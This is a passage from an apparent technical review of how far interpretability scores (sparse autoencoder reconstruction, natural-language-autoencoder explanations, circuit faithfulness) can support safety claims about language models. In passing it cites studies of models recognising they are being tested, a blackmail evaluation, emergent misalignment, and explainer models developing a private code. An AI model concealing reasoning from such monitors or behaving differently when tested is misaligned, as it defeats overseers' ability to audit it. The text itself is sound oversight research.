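Gao and colleagues found signs that increasing dictionary size alone would not capture all the missing variance. They fitted a formula to the unexplained variance of their GPT-4 dictionaries, and it fit much better with a term that doesn't shrink as the dictionary grows. At 64 active features per token, their published coefficients imply a floor of about 19% of the variance, and each doubling of the dictionary removes only about 12% of the unexplained variance above it. The floor is extrapolated from a fitted curve, so its exact value is uncertain.

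In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) studied the errors, which they call dark matter. They used published dictionaries for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B and about 247,000 activations. For each dictionary, they fitted the linear map that best predicts the error from the original activation, then tested it on held-out activations.

If a dictionary lacks a feature, its error contains the part of each activation that lies along that feature's direction, and a linear map can calculate that part from the activation. Random noise would be unpredictable. The linear maps predicted between 15% and 72% of the variance in the errors, depending on the dictionary. In a similar test, 70–95% of the variance in the errors' squared size was predictable. Large dictionaries also did badly on the same tokens as small ones.

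In the middle layers of the Gemma models, the predictable part of the error shrank as dictionaries grew, as expected if larger dictionaries capture missing features. The rest, which Engels and colleagues call nonlinear error, stayed about the same across a wide range of dictionary sizes when the number of active features also stayed about the same. New dictionaries trained on the nonlinear error alone had higher reconstruction error and less interpretable features than those trained on the predictable part. So the nonlinear error probably doesn't consist of ordinary features that a bigger dictionary would capture.

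Each part of the error still harmed the model's predictions roughly in proportion to its size. Choosing the active features more slowly and carefully barely reduced the nonlinear error, while using the output of dictionaries at earlier layers reduced it more. It is unknown whether the pattern holds in much larger models, but a developer who promises to fill the gaps with a bigger dictionary is assuming that the error is the kind that a bigger dictionary can reduce.

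Another response is to train dictionaries on a narrower domain. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, trained dictionaries for Gemma 2 on 195,000 medical questions and answers. These explained 15–20% more variance than Google's general-purpose dictionaries of the same size, left less linear error, and included features for taste sensations and infectious mononucleosis. O'Neill and colleagues conclude that a dictionary of reasonable size can learn all the features a field requires. Their evidence is that little is left unexplained, but that small remainder can still include many rare features. Still, "this dictionary covers medical text" is specific enough to test. The approach is less promising for deception, which can appear in any kind of text.

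### Bigger dictionaries can separate concepts worse

*SAEBench* is the broadest comparison of reconstruction scores with other measures of quality. Karvonen, Rager and their co-authors trained seven designs of dictionary, with about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 features, on Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M. Larger dictionaries generally recovered more of the loss and had features that were easier to explain, but in most designs they separated concepts less well.

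Feature absorption is part of the problem. Training rewards a dictionary for using few features at a time. A dictionary with separate features for pigs and mammals has to activate both for the word "pig", unless it adds the mammal direction to the pig feature and leaves the mammal feature off. The reconstruction is then just as accurate with one fewer active feature, but the mammal feature now means "mammal, except pigs". The feature for words beginning with "e" that doesn't activate on "elephant" is another example.

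An auditor who reads examples of text that activates such a feature will see nothing wrong, because the feature stays off in the exceptions. A "deception" feature could similarly stay off for one common kind of lie. To discover this, the auditor needs to count how many labeled examples of lies the feature misses.

In every design, absorption got worse as the dictionary got larger, though only slightly in Matryoshka dictionaries. These are trained so that smaller dictionaries nested inside them also reconstruct the activations on their own, which encourages separate features for general concepts. Matryoshka dictionaries did best on five of the eight measures at the usual levels of sparsity, but simpler designs beat them on loss recovered, so anyone choosing by reconstruction score would have passed over them.

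Tests that need labeled concepts can examine only a small fraction of a dictionary's features, and some of the scores are noisy. The Matryoshka design's advantage in removing spurious correlations didn't appear in Pythia-160M, perhaps because such a small model doesn't represent the concepts well.

### Tests where the true features are known

*SynthSAEBench* avoids the shortage of labels by generating artificial activations from 16,384 known features. Each activation has 768 numbers, and about 34 features are active at a time. Some features occur together, some are special cases of others, and they overlap because there are far more features than dimensions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained dictionaries with 4,096 entries and matched each entry to the true feature it resembled most. They scored each match by F1, which combines the share of the entry's activations that are correct with the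 share of the true feature's occurrences that the entry detects.

The best design, again Matryoshka, reached an average F1 of about 0.88. Probes trained with labels on the 4,096 most common features averaged 0.974. F1 measures only the quality of existing entries. With 4,096 entries for 16,384 features, even a perfect dictionary with one feature per entry would miss three quarters of the features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made the dictionaries too small on purpose because they assume that real dictionaries are always too small.

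The Matching Pursuit dictionary explained the most variance but was among the worst at finding features. It picks its active features one at a time, each time taking the one that best fits what is still unexplained. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made the true features overlap more, it explained more variance but its F1 fell, because it had learned to exploit chance overlaps.

The toy data suits dictionaries better than a real model would, because every feature is a straight direction by design. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore attribute the failures to the dictionaries and how researchers train them, and see this as a reason to keep improving them. A sceptic can reply that if dictionaries miss features even under these conditions, their results on real models deserve less trust for now. Both arguments seem right to me, within limits, and a developer writing a safety report today can use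 only the dictionaries that already exist. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* reports far lower recovery rates, 7–9% for most designs, but these came from different artificial data and a different scoring method, so they don't contradict the 0.88.

### Random baselines

The *Sanity Checks* comparison used partly frozen dictionaries with random parts. In 2025, Thomas Heap and three co-authors instead trained dictionaries on transformers with random weights. Automatic tests rated the resulting features about as interpretable as those from trained models.

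A random network has learned nothing, but its activations still depend on its input words. A dictionary can find a feature for a particular word in those activations, and such a feature is very easy to explain. A high average interpretability score may therefore largely reflect patterns in the text. A developer who reports one should also publish the result of the scrambled-weights check that Lan and colleagues recommend.

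The random baselines do not show that every feature is an artifact. Templeton and colleagues found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that activates on the names of functions that perform addition. It also activates for a function that calls another function that adds, but not if the second function multiplies. When they forced the feature on while the model was working out 1 × 2, the model answered 3 and explained that the function returned a sum. Recognising words can't explain these results. But they are evidence for only one feature, which the researchers chose and tested individually, and an average over a random sample of features does not provide this kind of evidence.

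### Practical tests and what defenders say

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published negative results from using dictionary features to detect harmful intent in users' prompts. Classifiers built on these features did worse than linear probes on the raw activations when the prompts differed from the training examples. Dictionaries trained on chat data narrowed the gap but did not close it. The team made dictionary research a lower priority, though it kept dictionaries as a tool and said they had helped it find misleading patterns in datasets.

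Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues found in 2025 that dictionary features made worse classifiers than logistic regression, a simple kind of probe, and *SynthSAEBench* reproduces this result with known features. *SAEBench* also reports that simpler methods beat dictionaries on several of its tasks. A probe is usually the better choice for a developer who already knows what to look for and has examples of it.

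Defenders of dictionaries mostly reply that people often don't know what to look for. When Templeton and colleagues asked Claude 3 Sonnet to forget a word, it answered that it had, although it cannot do this. A feature for internal conflict was active just before the answer. When they turned that feature up to twice its usual maximum, the model output the word and a statement that it couldn't really forget. They say they might not have thought to build a probe for internal conflict. They also tried making probes from the same few examples they had used to find features, and most of these probes failed to steer the model. They note that this comparison isn't quite fair, because probes normally get far more examples.

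OpenAI searched its GPT-4o dictionary in the same way to find out why training a model on a narrow set of bad answers can make it misbehave generally. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* reports that the search found a set of features for personas. A researcher can check a feature found this way by turning it up or down and watching what the model does. Features missing from the dictionary hardly matter for this purpose, but they matter a great deal when a developer searches a dictionary for signs of deception and reports finding none.

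## Text explanations that reconstruct activations and still say false things

A dictionary feature comes without a name, so someone has to read examples and guess what it represents. In May 2026, Anthropic published a method that skips this step by turning an activation into a few short passages of English. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) reports that the method helped in audits of Claude models before release, but that many of the statements in its explanations are false. In an example from Anthropic's accompanying announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the explanation of a couplet about a rabbit includes the words "Wearing my white jacket", which are not in the couplet.

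### From activation to text and back

A natural language autoencoder consists of two language models, both adapted from the model under study (the target):

1. The verbalizer is a full copy of the target. Its prompt asks for a description of an activation, and the activation itself takes the place of one token in the prompt. The verbalizer then writes four or five short passages.
2. The reconstructor is a copy that stops at the layer the activation came from. It gets only the text and produces an estimate of the activation.

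Training minimises the average of

‖*h* − *R*(*z*)‖²

where *h* is the activation, *z* is the verbalizer's text and *R*(*z*) is the reconstructor's estimate. The researchers first scale every activation to length 1, so a few enormous activations can't dominate the score. They report the result as variance explained.

Plain copies of the target can't do this at first, because a language model has never received an activation in place of a word. The researchers therefore began with a "warm start". They showed Claude Opus 4.5 snippets of text cut off at a random point and asked it what a language model must be "thinking about" there. Then they trained the verbalizer to produce these descriptions from the activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the descriptions. Claude saw only the snippets, so its descriptions are guesses about the target. After this stage, the reconstructions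 typically explain 30–40% of the variance.

In the main stage, the verbalizer writes descriptions, and reinforcement learning makes those with lower reconstruction error more likely. The reconstructor trains on the same descriptions at the same time. A penalty keeps the verbalizer's writing close to its warm-start style. The finished autoencoders for three Claude models explained 60–80% of the variance. Slava Chalnev independently developed much the same method in *Cycle consistent activation oracles*, published two months earlier.

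Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that the objective doesn't require the text to be true, or even readable. In early runs without the warm start, some verbalizers' text became garbled while variance explained kept rising.

### How much of the text is true

An explanation can make claims about the text the target was reading ("this is about Korean history") and about what the target is doing with it ("the model suspects a test"). Researchers can check the first kind by reading the text. They ran the autoencoder for Claude Opus 4.6 on web-like text, had a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, split each explanation into claims, and had it judge whether the text supported each one. The share that held up depended on how specific the claim was:

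| Type of claim | Example | Supported by the text |
|---|---|---|
| Theme | The text is about records of the Joseon dynasty | 64% |
| Entity | The text mentions a historical figure named Jungjong | 28% |
| Detail | An alleged quotation | 24% |

About seven or eight of every ten details in these explanations were unsupported. Most of the false claims were still related to the text. For example, one explanation named a particular Korean chronicle that the text didn't mention, though the text was about Korean historical records. The judge made some mistakes, so the percentages are approximate.

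Anthropic therefore advises people to read explanations for their themes and to confirm findings by other methods. It also gives more weight to claims that recur across nearby tokens. The researchers ran the autoencoder on the last ten tokens of each text and counted how often each claim about the final token also appeared at the earlier ones. Recurring claims were more likely to be true. This filter is sensible, but false claims can also recur because neighboring activations have much in common.

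The four autoencoders Anthropic released for open models do worse. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested them all with a different automated judge. They also gave another language model only the explanation and asked it to pick the text's true continuation from ten candidates.

| Target model | True continuation picked | Claims unsupported or contradicted |
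|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 98.0% | 92.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 96.6% | 83.1% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 98.2% | 76.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 99.0% | 76.4% |

The explanations contain a lot of information about the text, even though most of their claims fail the check. But an unsupported claim is not necessarily false, because the warm start teaches the verbalizer to describe what is likely to come next, and a correct prediction may have no support in the text so far.

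It isn't clear whether training makes false claims more common. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate stayed roughly flat during training for the Claude models. When Lek and colleagues retrained autoencoders for three open models by the same recipe, unsupported claims and writing defects increased as reconstruction improved. The two studies used different models, training algorithms and judges, so both findings may be right.

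### An autoencoder that started from falsehoods

In summer 2026, researchers in MATS, a training programme for AI safety research, tested how much the final explanations depend on Claude's initial guesses. They used Anthropic's released code to train autoencoders for Qwen-2.5-7B and changed only the warm-start descriptions.

The first change was to end every description with the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." Reinforcement learning removed it completely within the first 100 of about 780 iterations. The text had a length limit, and repeating the same sentence for every activation used up space without helping the reconstructor. In a second run, Claude wrote a love of Carthage into the descriptions themselves. This took a little longer to disappear, but after 200 iterations only 0.6% of explanations mentioned Carthage.

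In the third run, the researchers told Claude to write descriptions that were related to the text but entirely false. Given an advertisement for a workshop on *arpilleras*, a Latin American textile art, Claude wrote that the craft came from 14th-century Portuguese fishing villages. After training, the researchers took 1,000 new texts and had Claude Opus 4.8 score each claim in the explanations from 0 (false) to 1 (true), with generous partial credit. They call a claim "plausible" if it is true of the text, since nobody knows what is true of the model's computation.

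| | Normal start | False start |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained by the reconstructor when given Claude's descriptions | 61% | 33% |
| Variance explained by the finished autoencoder | 70% | 68% |
| Plausible claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims at the end | 7.6% | 0.7% |

99.3% of what the second autoencoder wrote was implausible, yet it lost only two points of variance explained. Reinforcement learning made its text slightly more truthful, but cut the normal autoencoder's plausible claims by almost two thirds.

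In a follow-up, one of the researchers used a warm start in which the descriptions quoted the last 64 tokens of the text. The resulting model wrote pastiche, which explained 67% of the variance, the same share as a fresh control. Its explanation of a passage from Aristophanes matched the tone but misstated the theme.

The main study used one small, fairly old model, 20,000 documents compared with Anthropic's 100,000, and an automated judge. Its control's claims were also true far less often than those of the autoencoder for Claude Opus 4.6, so the 7.6% is weak evidence about Claude. But the Opus autoencoder explained only 61% of the variance, so ranking the two by reconstruction would put the control first despite its less truthful claims.

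### How false text can reconstruct an activation

The MATS researchers suggest two explanations, which could both be right. One is that a few true fragments account for most of the reconstruction. Claude nearly always quoted the last word of the text correctly, even when told to make everything up, and an activation taken at the last word depends heavily on that word. *Some observations about NLA explanations*, a forum post, proposed that the final paragraph of an explanation matters most for reconstruction because it discusses the final token. Removing that paragraph ruins the reconstruction, while removing the other two barely affects it. The MATS researchers also trained an autoencoder on final paragraphs alone, and it explained 67% of the variance.

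Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, gives more direct evidence that individual claims hardly affect the reconstruction. Dingeto took 1,517 specific claims from explanations by the released Qwen autoencoder and replaced each with a false alternative. The reconstruction got noticeably worse for only about 2% of them. That figure is a lower bound because the test isn't very sensitive, since a similar check detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. Dingeto also found that probes recover specific facts from these activations much less accurately than the general gist. If a name isn't in the activation, the verbalizer can't get it from there, but its warm start trained it to write specifics anyway.

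The other possibility is that false details carry real information. In an example from Lek and colleagues, the text said that Jonn Hart is the stage name of a singer whose real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell. The explanation gave his real name as Kristopher Ellis, then as Scott Gellell, then as Tracy Ellzell. All three are wrong, but a reconstructor could learn from them that the text is about someone's real name and that the surname sounds something like "Ellzell".

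An independent researcher tested this on an autoencoder for another model, Qwen 3.6-27B, where about 90% of the specific claims in the explanations had no support. Replacing all names, numbers and quotations with others of the same type reduced the variance explained by 22 points. Rewriting the topics and style while keeping the specifics reduced it by only 7. Dingeto's 2% may differ because Dingeto changed one claim at a time, leaving other claims that could convey much the same thing. The researcher's results suggest that false names can be among the words in an explanation that help reconstruction most.

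In toy models, the verbalizer and reconstructor can also develop a private code. In all five standard training runs, Dingeto found false wording that the reconstruction depended on. Most of that dependence disappeared with a reconstructor that had never seen the pair's text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for such codes in the Claude autoencoders by paraphrasing explanations, shuffling their paragraphs and translating them into French. None of these changes reduced variance explained by much, so the false details there probably help reconstruction through their ordinary meaning, as when the name of the wrong Korean king still indicates that the text is about Korea.

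*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues more generally that a sentence has to pick out an activation to reconstruct it, but doesn't have to describe correctly what the activation does. In the explanation "this state responds to words like 'sorry', and it is the model deciding to soften bad news", the first half may be enough for the reconstruction. If so, the explanation would score just as well with a false second half, provided that half moved the estimate no further from the target.

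When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted claims from the explanations one at a time, removing true claims hurt reconstruction more than removing false ones. But removing false claims related to the text also hurt more than removing unrelated ones, as one would expect if closeness to the text mattered rather than truth. Both trends were noisy, and the researchers describe the reconstructor as only a weak check on any single claim.

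In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) used one released reconstructor to judge explanations of activations. An activation's own explanation beat explanations of other activations in all 320 comparisons, but it beat a version rewritten to include one false claim only 60.2% of the time. That second result is barely distinguishable from chance, since it comes from 35 cases and has a standard error of 6.7 points. Denamganaï also treated the verbalizer's original explanations as true, though some may already have been wrong.

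### Paying the verbalizer to tell the truth

The natural fix is to reward explanations for being true as well as for reconstructing the activations. The researcher who swapped the names also tried this, adding a bonus for the share of names and numbers in an explanation that appear in the original text. Over 800 further training steps, the share rose from 12% to 42% while variance explained stayed at about 41–42%, so false details weren't necessary for the reconstruction on this model. But the bonus only requires exact matches, so a verbalizer can earn it by copying a name from the text and saying something false about it.

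A more flexible judge has a different weakness, which is that explanations can satisfy it by being vague. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes an experiment that penalised false claims throughout training. False claims became rarer, but apparently because the explanations became vaguer and more hedged. A statement as vague as "The text concerns a person" is hard to fault. The paper's later recipe uses the judge only for a final 50 iterations, in which a Claude Opus model reads the text and some possible continuations and scores each explanation's accuracy from 1 to 9.

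Dingeto tried rewarding the verbalizer when the reconstruction depended on its claims. The reward went up, but a separate claim-by-claim audit showed no improvement, because the verbalizer had mainly learned to merge and rearrange sentences. Dingeto prefers to train the target model so that simple probes can read chosen facts from its activations, and then check the text against those probes. This worked in toy models and partly in Pythia-160M. The developer has to change the model itself and choose the facts in advance.

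Lek and colleagues left truth out of the reward and changed the reconstructor's task. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point north, south, east or west, and the explanation correctly narrows this down to "east or west". If the reconstructor guesses east, its squared error is 0 half the time and 4 the other half, which averages 2. Without the explanation, the same guess would have equally likely errors of 0, 4, 2 and 2, which also average 2, so the explanation earns no reward for halving the possibilities.

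Flow-NLA also gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation and asks it to remove the noise. If the noisy copy points north-east, an explanation that says "east or west" is now enough for the reconstructor to choose east. A smaller share of claims was unsupported or contradicted than with the same paper's standard autoencoders: 72% against 84% for Qwen-2.5-7B, 61% against 78% for Gemma-3-12B and 73% against 81% for Apertus, a Swiss open model. Accuracy at classifying the text from the explanation stayed within a percentage point. This is probably the most encouraging result so far, but well over half of the claims were still unsupported or contradicted.

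### Claims about what the model is thinking

All these rates concern claims about the input text. Safety reports are more likely to cite claims about the model's reasoning, and nobody has a rate for those because there is nothing to check them against. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore tested indirectly whether explanations can reveal that a model recognises it is being tested when it doesn't say so. They took 50 random tokens from each response and counted the transcript as "aware" if a grader found such recognition in the explanation for any of them. The grader agreed with two researchers on 97% of 186 hand-checked explanations.

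The measure then changed as predicted in three experiments. It was above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, compared with 4% (2 of 50) on transcripts of internal coding work. Pushing the model's activations towards "this is a test" raised it, and pushing them away lowered it. Rewriting test questions to look like real requests lowered it or left it unchanged.

Šekrst and Geld object that any internal state that responds to artificial-looking prompts would pass all three tests, even if it isn't a belief about being tested. They are right about the wording of the claim, but a developer who wants to know which of two test sets looks more artificial to the model can use the measure either way.

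A second group of tests edits the explanation and checks whether the target model's output changes. In the rabbit couplet, the researchers replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" and related words, then used the reconstructor to turn both versions of the explanation into activations. Adding the difference between the two to the target's activation changed the rhyme to "mouse" or "house" about half the time. In another case, they changed "even numbers are rewarded" to "penalized", and the model gave more odd numbers. That experiment was fragile, and the original behavior was hard to reproduce through Anthropic's public interface. Such tests show that the edited words correspond to something that affects the output, which can't be established from a reconstruction score alone.

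The verbalizer may also merely infer the input text and comment on it. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found that, on a standard set of questions for earlier activation-to-text methods, a model given only the input text did as well or better. But *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) provides a counterexample using four models, each fine-tuned in three versions to conceal a different secret word ("moon", "ship" or "snow"). The input text was identical for all three versions, yet the explanations named the right secret word at 14–27% of positions. So explanations can contain true information that isn't in the text, along with many false claims.

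### What to report beside the score

A developer who cites such explanations should report the share of checkable claims that are false, separately for themes, entities and details. The developer should also state which judge checked the claims, the judge's error rate and the kind of text used. The figures for Claude Opus 4.6 come from web-like text and may not hold for the long agent transcripts on which auditors use the tool.

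If a disclosure reports that explanations mention deception or testing, the more relevant figure is how often they do so in transcripts where there is none. That rate depends heavily on the counting rule. If one explanation in 1,000 mentions testing by mistake, and the mistakes are independent, a rule that flags a transcript when any of its 50 explanations mentions testing will wrongly flag about 5% of transcripts without testing (1 − 0.999⁵⁰). Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say their measure is useful for comparing conditions but isn't an estimate of how strongly the model believes it is being tested.

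The developer should also state which tokens it examined. The verbalizer writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so covering every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens is impractical. In a test of whether Claude would blackmail an engineer, the explanations for 50 sampled tokens showed awareness of being tested less often than Claude's written reasoning. The researchers think this is because the reasoning was thousands of tokens long and the sample usually missed the short passage about being tested. Even the explanations for tokens right next to that passage didn't mention it.

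## How much of a behavior a circuit accounts for

A dictionary feature or a text explanation describes a single activation. To explain how a model reaches an answer, researchers have to show how several components work together, usually by describing them as a circuit. They score a circuit by its faithfulness, the share of the model's behavior that remains when only the circuit is intact. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) described the circuit with the best-known score, 87%, in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model. The same circuit can score below 0% or above 100%, depending on how the test is set up.

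### Mary, John and 26 attention heads

In the indirect object identification (IOI) task, a model should continue the words "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". A simple rule solves the task: list the names, drop the one that occurs twice, and output the one that's left.

Wang and colleagues filled 15 sentence templates with random names and measured the logit difference, which is GPT-2's raw score for the right name minus its score for the wrong one. A difference of *d* makes the right name *e^d* times as likely as the wrong one. The difference averaged 3.56, which corresponds to a factor of about 35, and GPT-2 preferred the right name in 99.3% of sentences.

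To find the responsible components, the researchers worked backwards from the output. They replaced signals along one path at a time with signals from sentences containing three unrelated names, and looked for drops in the logit difference. They ended up with 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Three groups of heads carry out the rule:

- Duplicate token heads look back from the second "John" to the first and signal that the name is a repeat.
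- S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject) pass this signal to the end of the sentence, where it turns attention away from "John".
- Name mover heads attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.

Previous token heads and induction heads detect the repeated name by a second route. Negative name movers make the right answer less likely, perhaps to keep the model from being overconfident. Backup name movers do little of the copying unless the regular name movers are disabled.

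Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside the 26-head circuit with its average over sentences with three different names. The logit difference fell from 3.56 to 3.10, which is 87% of the original. They left all the MLP layers (the parts of the model that process each token separately) in place, and the model can't do the task if all of them after the first are disabled. So the 26 heads and all the MLP layers together account for the 87%.

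### A faithful circuit can be half the story

If a model contains two identical circuits for a task, each sufficient on its own, a researcher who finds only one will measure a faithfulness of 100% but miss half the mechanism. Wang and colleagues therefore added two criteria. Let *F* be the average logit difference, *M* the model, *C* the circuit and *K* any set of heads in *C*.

- Completeness: removing *K* should affect the circuit and the model equally, so |*F*(*C* without *K*) − *F*(*M* without *K*)| should be small for every *K*.
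- Minimality: every head should be needed, so for each head there should be some *K* such that, once *K* is gone, removing that head as well changes the circuit's score.

In the twin-circuit example, setting *K* to the whole known circuit reveals the problem, because the circuit stops working but the model still produces the behavior using the other twin.

The IOI circuit passed the minimality test, though some heads changed the logit difference by only about 1% of its original value. The circuit also seemed complete when the researchers removed random sets of heads or whole groups. But an algorithmic search for the worst sets found one with a gap of 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. A simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads was about as faithful as the full one, so the researchers could not have determined which was the better explanation from faithfulness alone.

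The backup heads also make it hard to predict the effect of removing the circuit. Disabling all the name movers lowered the logit difference by only 5%. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) therefore pairs faithfulness with a score called "kill", which measures how much removing the circuit damages the behavior, relative to removing all the components under study. If two circuits can each produce the behavior alone, either one would score 100% on faithfulness and 0% on kill. A developer who claims to have disabled the circuit behind a dangerous behavior needs a kill score, since a faithful circuit may have a backup.

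Wang and colleagues also used their circuit to predict a mistake. If GPT-2 relies on repetition to rule out a name, repeating "Mary" as well should make it choose the wrong name more often. When they inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", GPT-2 rated the wrong name as more likely than the right one in 23.4% of cases, up from 0.7%. When the inserted sentence repeated "John" instead, the rate was 0.4%. This test needs no ablation, so the problems below don't affect it. The researchers concede that someone could have found such sentences without knowing the circuit.

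### Six scores for one circuit

To disable a component, researchers must replace its output with something else. Zero ablation replaces it with zeros, mean ablation with the component's average output over a set of prompts, and resample ablation with its output on another prompt. Researchers can ablate whole components (nodes) or only particular connections between them (edges).

Here is an invented example. A model's logit difference for "Mary" over "John" is 4.0, with three contributions:

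- +3.6 from the connections listed in the circuit
- −0.6 from an unlisted connection between two of the circuit's heads, which works against the right name
- +1.0 from a head outside the circuit, of which 0.4 is a constant preference for "Mary" and 0.6 favors whichever name is right

A node-level test keeps the circuit's heads and all connections between them, so the −0.6 stays. An edge-level test also replaces the connection that produces it. The average covers equal numbers of "Mary" and "John" sentences. The resampled signals come from a sentence in which "John" is correct, so both contributions that depend on the correct name change sign.

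| What replaces the rest of the model | Node-level score | Edge-level score |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 3.0/4.0 = 75% | 3.6/4.0 = 90% |
| Averages | 3.4/4.0 = 85% | 4.0/4.0 = 100% |
| Signals from a "John" sentence | 2.8/4.0 = 70% | 4.0/4.0 = 100% |

The circuit is the same in all six cells. Both scores of 100% occur only because what the test removes and what it inserts happen to cancel out. In a real model the effects are more complicated, since the replacement signals also feed into the circuit's own heads and change what they do.

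Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, reran the IOI test in several ways. Edge-level ablation gave substantially higher scores than node-level ablation, with a median well above 100% in the version closest to what Wang and colleagues had claimed. Resampling gave lower scores than averaging, though for edges the difference wasn't statistically significant. Scores were also higher when sentences named the recipient second ("John and Mary … John gave") rather than first. Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier circuit studies and found that no two had used the same procedure.

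As with variance explained, it matters whether researchers divide the averages or average the ratios. Suppose the logit difference is 4.0 for the model and 3.0 for the circuit in one sentence, and 0.5 and 1.5 in another. Dividing the averages gives 2.25/2.25, or 100%, although the circuit is off by 1.0 both times. Averaging the two percentages, 75% and 300%, gives 187.5%. Wang and colleagues divided the averages, and the other method gives a much higher score for the IOI circuit too. A few individual sentences scored tens of thousands of percent. Faithfulness can exceed 100%, so it isn't really a share, although people report it as one. In *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024), a circuit in Pythia-70M scores 348%.

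Even in a model built from a known program, which circuit counts as correct can depend on the ablation method. Miller and colleagues examined a toy transformer compiled from a program that computes the proportion of x's so far at each position in a sequence. One connection, or edge, in the model carries only the position. Resampling replaces its signal with one from another sequence, which contains the same positions, so the edge looks unnecessary. Zero ablation erases the positions, and the model fails. Three automatic circuit-finding algorithms had seemed to make mistakes on this model. They had used resampling, or an approximation of it, but were compared with a reference circuit that assumed zero ablation. When the reference circuit assumed resampling and all three algorithms worked on edges, they made no mistakes.

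Miller and colleagues conclude that the task a circuit has to perform depends on the ablation used to test it. If researchers replace the activations outside an indirect object identification (IOI) circuit with zeros, the circuit has to include whatever makes the model output a name at all. If they use average activations from similar sentences instead, the circuit only has to choose between the names. Both tests are reasonable, but a reader can't interpret "87% faithful" without knowing which one the researchers used.

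### When the score prefers the worse circuit

If every method ranked circuits in the same order, the differences in level would matter less. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested this with pairs of equally large circuits. They made variants of known circuits by swapping some components for others. They ran each circuit on 100 new prompts and checked how often its answer matched the intact model's or, on a task about years, how often its answer was correct. The circuit with the higher rate was the better one of the pair. They then counted how often faithfulness favored the worse one:

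| Task | Resample | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects | 6.1% | 24.7% | 19.5% |
| Years (the end year must be later than the start year) | 4.4% | 6.2% | 53.4% |

On the year task, faithfulness under zero ablation favored the worse of two circuits more often than the better one. When it did, the worse circuit gave a correct year about 26 percentage points less often than the other. Among circuits from four automated search methods, faithfulness under resampling favored the worse circuit in 13–24% of pairs. Geng and colleagues picked 100 persistent errors and restored some of the model's original signals, which reversed 96 of them. This supports their view that the artificial signals cause many of the errors.

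However, their comparison favors resampling, because they ran the circuits with resampled signals to get the answers. They report that the published IOI circuit agrees with the model's answers 99% of the time, while Wang reports that it recovers 87% of the logit difference. Both figures can be right, because the margin between two names can shrink without changing which name scores higher.

Some researchers also use the score to decide how large a circuit to keep. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) selects the smallest circuit that reaches 85% faithfulness. Because the 85% is a chosen threshold, the result is the circuit's size. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, scores circuits on six criteria instead of one, including whether the search finds the same circuit on different samples of data and whether the circuit's score holds when the prompts are paraphrased.

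### A benchmark for circuit searches

In 2025, researchers from more than ten institutions published a common test for methods that search for circuits. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB* (the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark), define faithfulness as

*f* = (*m*(circuit) − *m*(empty)) / (*m*(model) − *m*(empty))

where *m* is a logit difference and "empty" means that every component has been ablated. They have each method propose circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them, and plot *f* against size. Two numbers summarise the curve. The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under it, so it rewards finding whatever helps the model get the answer right. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and the line *f* = 1, so it rewards circuits that behave like the model, and 0 is perfect.

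These are some of the CMD scores. Edge attribution patching (EAP) uses gradients to estimate how much each connection matters, and EAP-IG is a slower, more accurate version.

| Search method | Indirect objects, GPT-2 | Indirect objects, Llama-3.1-8B | Hard science questions, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| EAP with averages | 0.29 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| EAP with signals from a contrasting prompt | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
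| EAP-IG with signals from a contrasting prompt | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.22 |

The good methods clearly beat chance but do worse on realistic exam questions than on the textbook task. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports that a newer method, RelP, has the best CMD on three of the five tasks for Llama 3.1. The benchmark ablates with signals from contrasting prompts, so searches that use the same signals have an advantage, as the difference between the two EAP rows shows.

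A method can have a low CMD even if its small circuits are poor, because CMD measures the area over all circuit sizes from 0 to 100%, and half of that range is circuits that contain more than half of the model. A method whose circuits were useless up to 1% of the connections and perfect from 2% would score about 0.01. People want small circuits because they can read them, and *Slaying the Hydra* proposes summaries that give those circuits more weight. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) raises a different objection, that methods get a worse CMD for correctly finding components that work against the right answer.

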